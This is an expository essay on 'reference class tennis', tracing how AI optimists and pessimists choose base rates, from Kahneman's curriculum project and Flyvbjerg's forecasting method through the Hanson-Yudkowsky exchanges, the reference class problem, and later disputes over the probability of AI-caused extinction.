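# Reference class tennis: how AI optimists and pessimists choose and use base rates

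## Base rates, the outside view and the origin of "reference class tennis"

In reference class tennis, each side of a dispute answers the other's comparison with past cases by offering a different one, and neither gives a rule for choosing between them. The name comes from online arguments, mostly between 2008 and 2010, over whether and how suddenly self-improving machines would transform the world. The pattern has recurred ever since in debates about the risks of advanced AI.

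An AI optimist thinks AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI pessimist thinks such a catastrophe is likely enough to be a leading concern.

Optimists often cite earlier panics over technology, most of which proved unfounded. Pessimists cite species that lost out to more capable rivals. Others cite steam power and electricity, which changed most of the economy without ending it. Each group is appealing to a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a stated set of cases, called the reference class. Both terms were in use long before anyone applied them to AI, and their standing in the debate owes a good deal to research on why people misjudge how long their own projects will take.

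### Kahneman's curriculum project

In an April 2023 podcast interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he knew no better way to define a reference class than to tell how he came upon the idea. In the 1970s he had persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The estimates clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half.

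Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox was embarrassed to realise that about 40% of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

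The reference class here is earlier curriculum teams, and the base rate of failure is 40%. The team's own estimate was an inside view, a prediction of a case from its own details and the mechanisms that seem to drive it. The members extrapolated from the number of chapters they planned and the time two chapters had taken. They did not allow for divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies, which were each unlikely but numerous enough that some long delay was likely. Fox's answer was an outside view. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, which is predicting a case from the recorded outcomes of similar cases. Writers have since stretched it to cover many other methods, including extrapolating trends and deferring to experts.

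Kahneman wanted forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust for what they know about the specific case. He called the starting figure a "baseline prediction", the best guess about a case when one knows only its category. Someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York should start with the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. A statistician would call the starting point a prior, the probability one assigns before weighing the specific evidence. Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average was such an adjustment, and it made an already pessimistic forecast slightly more pessimistic.

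The story proves very little by itself. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He defends the outside view on general grounds, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. That condition was easy to meet in the curriculum project because everyone could see which teams to count.

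### The method and the evidence for it

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a working procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps for forecasting a particular project:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, using credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
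3. Compare the project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The planner moves the best guess towards the average of the reference class and widens the range of uncertainty towards the range seen in that class, without trying to foresee the particular events that will delay the project. Kahneman's team guessed two years, while the midpoint of Fox's range was eight and a half. A forecaster who moved only halfway between those figures would have predicted just over five years, and would still have had to allow for a 40% chance that the textbook would never be finished.

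In Flyvbjerg's data, transport projects cost more than forecast by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Poor data and models would have produced errors that scattered around zero and shrank as the models improved, so Flyvbjerg instead blamed optimism and deliberate misstatement by promoters competing for funds. A planner can avoid both by basing the forecast on the results of finished projects. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport and the Treasury decided to use this method to appraise large transport projects.

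These figures show that ordinary forecasts are biased, but Flyvbjerg relies on psychological experiments for the claim that the outside view does better. In one, new college students expected on average to outperform 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole group. Researchers asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for the same prediction, and the average was 20% lower. The second group was still overconfident.

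The two results that AI debaters cite most often come from studies of Christmas shopping and homework by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. Yudkowsky (2010) retells both in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In the shopping experiment, people who described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a finishing date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so picturing the details made people more optimistic without making them finish sooner. In the homework study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered "one day before deadline", so like Fox, they already knew the right figure but had not used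 it.

The homework study supports the outside view more directly, since the students' own record gave the correct forecast. The shopping study is mainly evidence against the inside view. In both studies, the reference class was a person's earlier performance at nearly the same task, and nobody had a reason to contest it. Flyvbjerg warned that a forecaster who relies on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both warnings would apply to an existential catastrophe from advanced AI.

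### How the method reached the argument about AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was applying Kahneman's distinction to technology by October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later one of the best-known AI pessimists, replied that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI.

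Hanson proposed a class anyway. He suggested collecting the many past predictions of events that the predictors insisted were unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in the same thread, objected that Hanson had a good idea of the answer when he picked the class, and asked why he shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose name ends in "N". Hanson replied that people nearly always treat their important problems as unique, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view tends to improve on it. This 2005 exchange already contained the whole dispute that was later named "reference class tennis".

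The debate resumed in June 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, this time about the "singularity", a loose term for the break in history that some futurists expect from machines more intelligent than people. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) grouped it with past jumps in growth, the most recent being farming and industry. He argued that early movers had gained less from each successive jump, so the next should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception.

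Yudkowsky responded with an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. Plato defends this inference as an outside view. His opponent asks why death should resemble sleep rather than a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Plato reasonably replies that once people may argue about reference classes, every manager of a late software project will claim that it belongs with the projects that finished on time.

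In November of that year, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted in *The Weak Inside View* that anyone who took the outside view of something truly new would end up arguing about which historical cases were similar. The same day, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

The phrase itself seems to have first appeared a year later, in an argument about climate science. On 25 November 2009, a blogger using the name taw posted *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* on the forum LessWrong. The post observed that climate scientists could be classed as mainstream scientists, as practitioners of "highly politicized science", or as scientific prophets of doom (taw, 2009). taw thought the first group usually right, the second wrong far more often, and the third nearly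 always wrong, and saw no clear criterion for choosing among them. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis". He wrote this three months before the essay in which he applied the phrase to Hanson and taw.

In January 2010 taw turned to AI with much less hesitation. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* grouped belief in a singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Commenters disputed the figure, some of them citing the Industrial Revolution. taw invited readers to find a reference class that made a singularity probable. Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, also with a success rate of zero, and added "PONG".

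Yudkowsky's essay of February 2010 compared three reference classes: taw's failed beliefs in a new world, Hanson's jumps in growth and one of his own. He wrote that if he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with the largest changes in how optimisation (the search for designs that succeed) works. The two earlier members of that class were the origin of life and the beginning of design by humans rather than evolution. He drew from it the lesson that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too conservative. But he did not rest his case on this. He preferred to reason about causes, and he thought the results of the homework experiments held only where the cases are as alike as homework assignments. He also complained that the game can never be lost, because whatever happens, people will say that it resembled the origin of life if one AI suddenly pulls ahead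 of the world, farming if the whole economy accelerates, or the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had written a great deal about the singularity beyond that one projection, and that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. He suggested that both sides set out the concepts they relied on and compare how well each had worked in the past. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to cut arguments short, but maintained that Hanson's 2008 post had done so by treating further argument about details as a sign of vanity.

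The three classes also address somewhat different questions. taw's class is about whether anything world-changing will happen. Hanson more or less assumed a transition and asked how fast and how unequal it would be, while Yudkowsky's class is about whether past trends are a safe guide. None of the classes measures how often new technologies have led to an existential catastrophe, so none directly gives a probability of one.

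### The moves in the contest

Reference class tennis begins when someone places AI in a class and cites that class's base rate, as taw did with 0%. An opponent denies that AI belongs in that class and offers another with a different base rate. The first speaker can then reject the new class and offer another, and so on.

Most of the difficulty lies in judging claims that a case is an exception to its reference class. A student who says "this time will be different" has usually said so before, and the homework results are a good reason to ignore it. Hanson's warning about excuses applies the same suspicion to AI. Yet the speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue who denies that death is like sleep is also claiming an exception, and he is right. Since the two claims take the same form, judging them requires some knowledge of essays and of death.

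Someone who only denies that a case belongs to a reference class can seem to be making excuses, but someone who offers a rival class has an outside view too and can accuse the opponent of ignoring it. Yudkowsky and Hanson had a brief exchange of this kind in comments in February 2010, over whether it is safe to broadcast messages to aliens. Hanson thought the obvious class was previous contacts between societies. Yudkowsky asked why one should not extrapolate from the trend in those contacts, which had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, to very peaceful aliens. He wrote that in cases like these, people search for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold. That may be true of many people, but a sincere forecaster can also have to choose between rival classes with no conclusion in mind.

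One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, which is known as the reference class problem. A commenter under taw's 2009 post gave the example of meeting a bear. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are not dangerous, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most carnivorous predators are dangerous. Even a forecaster working alone has this problem. It becomes tennis when two people in an argument each pick the class that suits their side and neither says why the other should accept it. taw noted that the trouble does not arise if everyone agrees on the class in advance, as people can when they forecast the cost of public works.

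In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson tried to resolve the dispute by applying the outside view to the choice of method. He argued that anyone who sets aside an outside view because inside views work better on some kind of topic is relying on another outside view, about how the two methods have performed in similar situations. The argument is fair, but comparing the methods' records requires a reference class of forecasting problems, and people can disagree about that class too. It also requires data, which commenters on both sides of the 2009 and 2010 threads were still asking someone to collect.

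### How tennis differs from similar faults

Base-rate neglect means ignoring a base rate, as Fox did when he estimated about two years despite knowing the history of the other teams. Flyvbjerg reports that Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky thought this neglect was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. The remedy is to ask for the base rate. In reference class tennis, however, everyone already has one, and asking for more only prolongs the argument.

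Cherry-picking means selecting unrepresentative cases from a reference class that is already settled. To support the claim that scientific predictions of doom always fail, taw named two people, Paul Ehrlich on overpopulation and Matt Simmons on peak oil. A complete list of such predictions would show whether these two are typical, but not whether warnings about AI belong on the list. Faults in selecting cases and in choosing the class often occur together. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2005 that when no ready-made list of cases exists, people have to decide for themselves what counts as an instance, and the ones that come to mind tend to fit their thesis.

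A plain analogy likens one thing to another without claiming a frequency. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may have good reasons, which a listener can examine one at a time. Someone playing reference class tennis also wants the authority that the outside view earned through forecasts about essays and railways. In 2005, Yudkowsky described this as analogy dressed up "in statistical lingerie". The distinction blurs when a class is very small, because a base rate of 100% from two cases adds hardly anything to the analogies with those cases. Hanson counted perhaps four past transitions, and Yudkowsky's class had two members besides AI.

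## Why choosing a reference class takes judgement about the case

A forecaster who wants a base rate for advanced AI has to choose a reference class first. The claim that this choice takes judgement about AI itself rests on three premises:

1. Every case belongs to many classes.
2. The outcome is more frequent in some of those classes than in others.
3. The frequencies alone do not settle which class to use.

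If all three premises are true, anyone who picks a class is relying on something besides frequencies, probably beliefs about what drives the outcome, which make up an inside view. Someone who quotes a base rate for AI would then already have taken a position on how AI systems behave, or on how societies respond to them, perhaps without noticing. The first two premises are easy to defend. Philosophers and statisticians have tried several times to get around the third by finding a rule for choosing a class, and some of their rules work well in the right conditions.

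### One smuggler and his many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. Its most discussed modern example is a sentencing dispute in New York, which Buchholz recounts in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (2023). In December 1991, officers at John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. The trial court multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. Its judgment was overturned because the sentencing rules required "specific evidence" about the earlier trips. The next estimate used records of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips.

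Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all smugglers at that airport, smugglers in general, airline passengers, and toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he worked. Each class would have given a very different figure. The first estimate also used a reference class, whose only member was Shonubi.

The second premise does not always hold. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin points out that when different classes give similar estimates, it hardly matters which one a forecaster uses. But the premise does hold in the AI dispute. In 2010 taw and Yudkowsky each cited a class of beliefs with a success rate of 0%, and the two classes supported opposite conclusions.

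Common sense rules out some reference classes, and nobody proposed sentencing Shonubi as a toll collector. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2009) explains why this doesn't help a court much. Suppose a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make the ordinary risk look small, her lawyer compares her with women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defence compares her with smokers, or with women who take hormone supplements. Neither side will offer a silly class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, because a jury wouldn't take it seriously. The jury therefore hears only plausible classes that conflict, and Cheng thinks its choice among them is more or less arbitrary.

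### Rules for making the choice

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, proposed in 1949 that a forecaster should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class takes more of the known facts into account, but it has fewer members, so its statistics are less reliable, and a class with one member gives no statistics at all. The typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a forecaster needs four times as many cases to halve it.

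Reichenbach's rule works when the candidate classes are nested, as men over fifty are within the class of men. Often the classes only overlap. Buchholz gives the example of a dark-haired man who weighs more than 80 kilograms, when reliable figures exist for dark-haired men and for men of that weight, but not for men who are both. Both classes are narrower than all men, but neither is narrower than the other.

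Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, added a test for which narrowings are worth making. Within a broad class A, a feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if learning that a member has C changes the probability of B, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). Salmon advised dividing the class by every feature known to be relevant and by no others. Dividing smugglers by the colour of their shoes would leave fewer records in each class without improving the estimate. The test is a real difficulty for the third premise because it uses only frequencies. Given enough records of smugglers, anyone could check whether nationality or shoe colour is correlated with the weight of the package, without any theory of smuggling.

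Franklin builds on the same idea. He argues that the right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features, and that a forecaster can learn which features are relevant either by measuring correlations or from prior knowledge. This is hard to apply when too few cases share them all. In his example, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, only 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of what to conclude about Jones "unsolved", and says that people may be reduced to arguing over whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth. Reichenbach thought one should draw no conclusion until someone had gathered data on cases that belong to both classes.

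Like Jones, advanced AI may belong to two reference classes. It is a new technology and, if the pessimists are right about its abilities, also a rival more capable than humans. There are many past cases of new technologies and of species meeting more capable rivals, but none of a technology that was a more capable rival to humans. Before the event, nobody can follow Reichenbach's advice to collect data on the overlap, so optimists and pessimists are left arguing over which feature matters more.

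Cheng offers a more technical solution, which is to treat a reference class as a statistical model and choose the class by deciding how complex the model should be. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A curve that passes through every point will fit these students perfectly but predict the next group badly, because it treats chance variation as a pattern. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the curve. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, such as the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. A court could score both parties' classes and use the one with the better score.

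Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model. He thinks this is acceptable in law, because a court only has to choose between the classes that the parties propose. Reference class tennis also has two sides that each propose a class, but these scores can only compare models that predict the same outcome from the same data. Every class that anyone proposed for Shonubi could have gone into one table of people, with a column for grams of heroin. Extinct species and unfounded technology panics can't share a table in this way, because they are different kinds of thing, and "the species died out" and "the feared harm never came" are not values of one variable.

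Even with a common table, the method can fail when many features matter and cases are few. Buchholz argues that a forecaster must then either include all the relevant features and fit the noise, or drop some and use a class that ignores things known to matter. He thinks that deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most current AI, escape this trade-off in some settings because they can use a very large number of features and still predict new cases well. These networks need a great many observations, which insurers and hospitals have. Insurers and hospitals also make thousands of predictions, so they can test two rival models against what happened to the people on whom the models disagreed, whereas a forecast of one unrepeated event can't be checked this way.

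The remaining proposal is to choose the reference class by causes. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher, argued for this in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), using the example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise the scores without teaching the children any better. Someone who knew the law only as a regularity might expect central banks to fail similarly when they target national output. They mostly don't, because although the manager of a shoe factory could falsify its sales, one factory has almost no effect on the national total, so the manager would gain nothing. People who understand this mechanism can tell which cases the law covers. Armstrong concludes that reference class tennis stops once there is a model that explains the data well. That seems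 right, but such a model replaces the reference class with an inside view, as the argument from the three premises predicts.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that reference class problems aren't limited to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Versions of the other main interpretations have them too, he argues, including versions of subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. In his view, the versions that escape these problems constrain probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should act on them. A subjectivist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% still has to decide which facts about AI to take into account and how much weight to give each. Two people who know the same facts can reach different numbers because they classify AI differently.

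The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it holds when the relevant features have never occurred together before. When records are plentiful and all describe the same outcome, a forecaster can use frequencies to find out which features matter, and needs little theory to choose a class.

### Spreading great events over history

In 2024 two American essayists had an argument in which they spelled out every step. One of them, Freddie deBoer, objected in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform human life soon. He took the human species to be about 250,000 years old and gave it another 50,000, for a total of 300,000. Harari might live for 100 of those years, and deBoer asked how likely it was that those 100 years include the most important period in human history. He gave the share as .33%, but 100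 divided by 300,000 is 0.033%, which strengthens his point.

deBoer named his principle after the one in cosmology, which holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. He accepted that some generation might live in a special time. His claim was that anyone who says so about their own needs extraordinary evidence, all the more because people are naturally inclined to overrate the importance of their own era.

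The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the calculation is correct for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but wrong for events that depend on people or on what people have already invented. For the greatest playwright in history, one should spread the chances evenly over everyone who has ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive now, and for the most important invention, over technological and economic progress. Alexander worked through four of the several ways to measure progress, using deBoer's life so far as the period.

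| What the chances are spread over | Share within one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | 7% |
| Productivity growth, counted proportionally | 15% |
| World output growth, counted proportionally | 20% |
| Productivity growth, counted in absolute terms | 35% |
| World output growth, counted in absolute terms | 66% |

The largest figure is about 2,000 times the smallest. World output rose from roughly $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of the present total was added in that time. Alexander preferred to count proportionally, giving each doubling the same weight. He reasoned that a farming revolution that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than a new tractor that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, although the tractor adds slightly more grain.

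Counting growth proportionally also requires choosing when history starts. A tripling of output makes up a fifth of all proportional growth only if output has tripled five times in total, or grown 243-fold. If the series started early enough to contain ten triplings, the same lifetime would account for a tenth. Alexander settled on 15%, using productivity figures he said he had estimated by eye from a published paper.

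Each row of the table is based on an assumption about what causes great events. Spreading them over calendar years means assuming that the number of people and what they know make no difference, so a weapon able to destroy civilisation was as likely to appear in the century after 184,500 BC as in the twentieth century. Spreading them over people means assuming that each person has the same chance of producing one, whether born into a band of hunters or near a university. Spreading them over growth means assuming that advances come out of earlier advances. Most people will find this last assumption the most plausible for nuclear weapons or AI because of what they believe about how inventions happen, not because of the frequencies, which fit all six rows.

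Alexander also tested the calendar view against history. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false. This happened within deBoer's lifetime, but on the calendar view, the chance of that was about 0.03%. One event chosen after the fact is usually weak evidence, but this probability is so low that the weakness hardly matters.

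To turn the 15% into a forecast, Alexander borrowed Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of farming or industry. Two such changes have happened. If they were scattered at random over all past growth, a stretch with 15% of that growth would contain 0.3 of them on average, with a 28% chance of at least one. He rounded this to about 30%. Because the calculation describes the past, using it as a forecast assumes that the next lifetime will bring roughly as much proportional growth as the last. If it brings half as much, the chance drops to about 15%.

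None of this gives the probability of an existential catastrophe, since a change as large as the Industrial Revolution need not kill anyone. For an apocalypse, Alexander tentatively suggested 7%, because if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. As he noted, that figure measures how surprised a person should be to find themselves in the last generation. It doesn't measure how likely the end is to come soon, because humanity might last for millions of years and trillions of lives.

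deBoer answered in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. He maintained that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. He added that on Alexander's scheme a person living in the 1810s, the 1860s or the 1910s had as much reason to think their time extraordinary, although Alexander plainly thinks the present matters more. And he argued, citing the economist Robert Gordon, that progress had slowed sharply since about 1970 and might well slow further.

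Both writers can accept the point about ordinary times, because a 30% chance of a great change leaves a 70% chance of none. The comparison with the 1810s is fair, and Alexander can accept it too. Someone alive then who gave a 30% chance to a great economic change would have been reasonable, and was in fact living through one. The comparison does count against anyone who is nearly certain, from the growth argument alone, that the present is special.

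The slowdown is the strongest of the three replies because it challenges the assumption about future growth. deBoer supported it by imagining two Americans. One, taken from the 1910s to 1960, would find that most homes had running water, electricity and a car. The other, taken from 1960 to 2010, would find better versions of things they already had. One of his measures is infant mortality, which fell from about 15% to 2.6% in the first period and from 2.6% to 0.6% in the second. The first fall is six times as large in percentage points, but the proportional falls are much closer, by factors of almost six and more than four. How much progress has slowed therefore depends partly on the same choice between absolute and proportional counting that produced the spread in the table.

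Both writers agreed that specific evidence could override the starting figure. Alexander called priors "easy-come, easy-go". A baby has a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. A reader of deBoer's essay used flying as an example. Only about one departure in ten million ends with the loss of the aircraft, but passengers who have just seen a wing come off should not rely on that figure. The remaining dispute is whether recent AI is like the detached wing or, as deBoer thinks, like ordinary turbulence, and no way of spreading events over history can settle it.

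### How alike the cases have to be

In his 2010 essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster may stop at the base rate when the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to each other. He compared a good reference class to a barrel of balls. Hundreds of earlier draws from a barrel are an excellent guide to the next draw, even for a person who knows nothing about how the balls got there. Students' homework meets this condition because one student's essays in January, February and March differ from each other about as much as any of them differs from the essay due in April, and the forecaster picked the April essay in the same way as the rest.

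The condition closely resembles an explicit assumption in machine learning. As Buchholz explains, the standard theory assumes that the cases a system learns from and the cases it is later used on are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, good performance on the old cases is evidence of good performance on new ones. Without it, a system that fits the old cases closely may still do badly on new ones.

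Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI fails the test against every proposed class. His condition is a sensible safeguard, but applying it still takes judgement. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so to say that AI differs too much from farming, one has to know which differences matter. A large economic change with humans in charge and one without them look similar to someone who thinks markets shape the result, but completely different to someone who thinks the goals of the most capable agent shape it.

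We can still check part of the condition without settling this. If the members of a class are alike, we should be able to predict each one from the others. For example, we could hide one student's March result and estimate it well from the other months. The same test would show very little for a class of two or four members. A class that fails the test is a poor guide to a new case, but passing would not prove that the new case belongs in the class.

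Hanson replied under the essay that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Both describe a case using abstractions, such as "growth rate" or "self-improvement", that keep some features and leave out the rest. Outside views tend to use surface features whose values are widely known, while inside views tend to use features of a thing's internal workings and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions are, and his main criticisms of Yudkowsky's arguments were about whether their abstractions were appropriate. He asked Yudkowsky what details "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why leaving them out is reasonable in this case, and how other people who tried to use those abstractions had fared.

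Yudkowsky asked how the argument was supposed to continue after one person says their reference class is better because their abstractions are closer to the surface. He proposed listing the historical events without their labels, to see how much one could infer from them about the case at hand. He expected that the invention of agriculture, described this way, would imply little about self-improving AI.

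The exchange between deBoer and Alexander helps show that an abstraction can be easy to measure and still have nothing to do with the outcome, two issues that Hanson's reply doesn't separate. Calendar time is about as close to the surface as a measure can be, since everyone agrees how long a century is. Productivity growth is an economist's construction, and its values for the distant past are little better than guesses. Yet calendar time gives absurd answers about inventions, while productivity growth gives tolerable ones. Hanson's advice to look at track records would rule out calendar time, which has a terrible record of predicting when inventions appear. His stated preference for well-grounded abstractions is easier to defend than any preference for surface ones.

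Armstrong raised the same question about Hanson's own class of growth jumps. He doubted that any one explanation could cover the evolution of the human brain, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, since each already has a decent local explanation. He thought an apparent trend through so few data points could be coincidence. A commenter replied that the last three transitions might share a cause in how innovations spread through denser populations. The commenter also said that Armstrong had repeated his conclusion without giving the strong reasons he claimed to have. Both assumed that the jumps form a usable class only if they share a cause.

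### Whether AI extinction has a usable class

In a July 2024 essay aimed at governments, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted theory, or personal judgement backed by a track record. They thought all three fail for AI extinction.

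Narayanan and Kapoor called the uniqueness of AI extinction "a matter of degree, not kind", and placed forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is accurate enough for the business. Political events are harder. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known studies of forecasting skill, noted that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, yet someone could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction much further along the spectrum. They think the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it,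 and that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths provide no evidence about either.

They contrasted this with asteroids. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extend that relationship to rare large impacts, and use physics to estimate what size of impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. So an event can be unprecedented in human experience and still have an appreciable probability, if smaller events of the same kind are common and a well-tested theory connects them to it. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory connecting small AI accidents to extinction.

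For personal judgement, they turned to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, generalists with top records in tournaments on short-run questions, was 0.38%, with a quarter of them above 1% and a quarter close to zero.

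Narayanan and Kapoor argued that track records cannot show which forecasters to believe, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks can still have an excellent record. They compared a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They added that the opposite error is punished severely, because under the logarithmic rule a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. This gives forecasters who are unsure a reason to err on the high side.

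That last step depends on the forecast being exactly zero, or so close to it that one surprise would ruin the forecaster's record. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million to events that actually happen one time in ten thousand. Over a thousand such forecasts, there is a 90% chance that none of the events will happen and the forecaster will look faultless. So a good record on everyday questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of a rare catastrophe is right, whether the estimate is very low or high.

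The same holds for the lack of a reference class. If no past frequency supports a 10% risk, none supports 0.01% either, so an optimist who is confident that the risk is tiny needs other grounds. A reader raised this under the essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader also asked whether policies, if they should make sense even when the risk is negligible, should also make sense when it is high.

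Narayanan and Kapoor partly answered this in a footnote to their essay. They held that people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate have to justify the estimate, and that nobody was proposing restrictions because of a low one. This is a principle about who owes whom a justification in a liberal democracy. A reader can accept it and conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of a survey of guesses, but it does not make the risk any smaller. Their own claim that restrictions would increase the risk does not strictly need a number, just as a doctor can know that smoking raises a patient's risk without knowing the patient's exact chances. But it does need a view about how AI development could cause or prevent disaster. That view is causal reasoning about AI with no reference class behind it, and they regarded the pessimists' version of such reasoning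 as speculation.

They also remarked that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist while putting the chance of doom at 15%. They said this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a figure of about 0.015%. They were making a point about what the word means, not estimating the risk. An optimist who did put the risk at 0.015% would need to argue for that figure as much as Khan would for hers.

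*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of rational belief. It defines a canonical probability as one that stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies, because new measurements of orbits would move almost any starting opinion towards the same figure. The essay argues that no such evidence brings opinions together on AI catastrophe. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one theory predicted the observation than the other. If a theory that AI ends in doom and a theory that all goes well both predict another year without disaster, the ratio is close to 1. People who started at nine to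 one in favour of doom and nine to one against will therefore both stay close to those odds.

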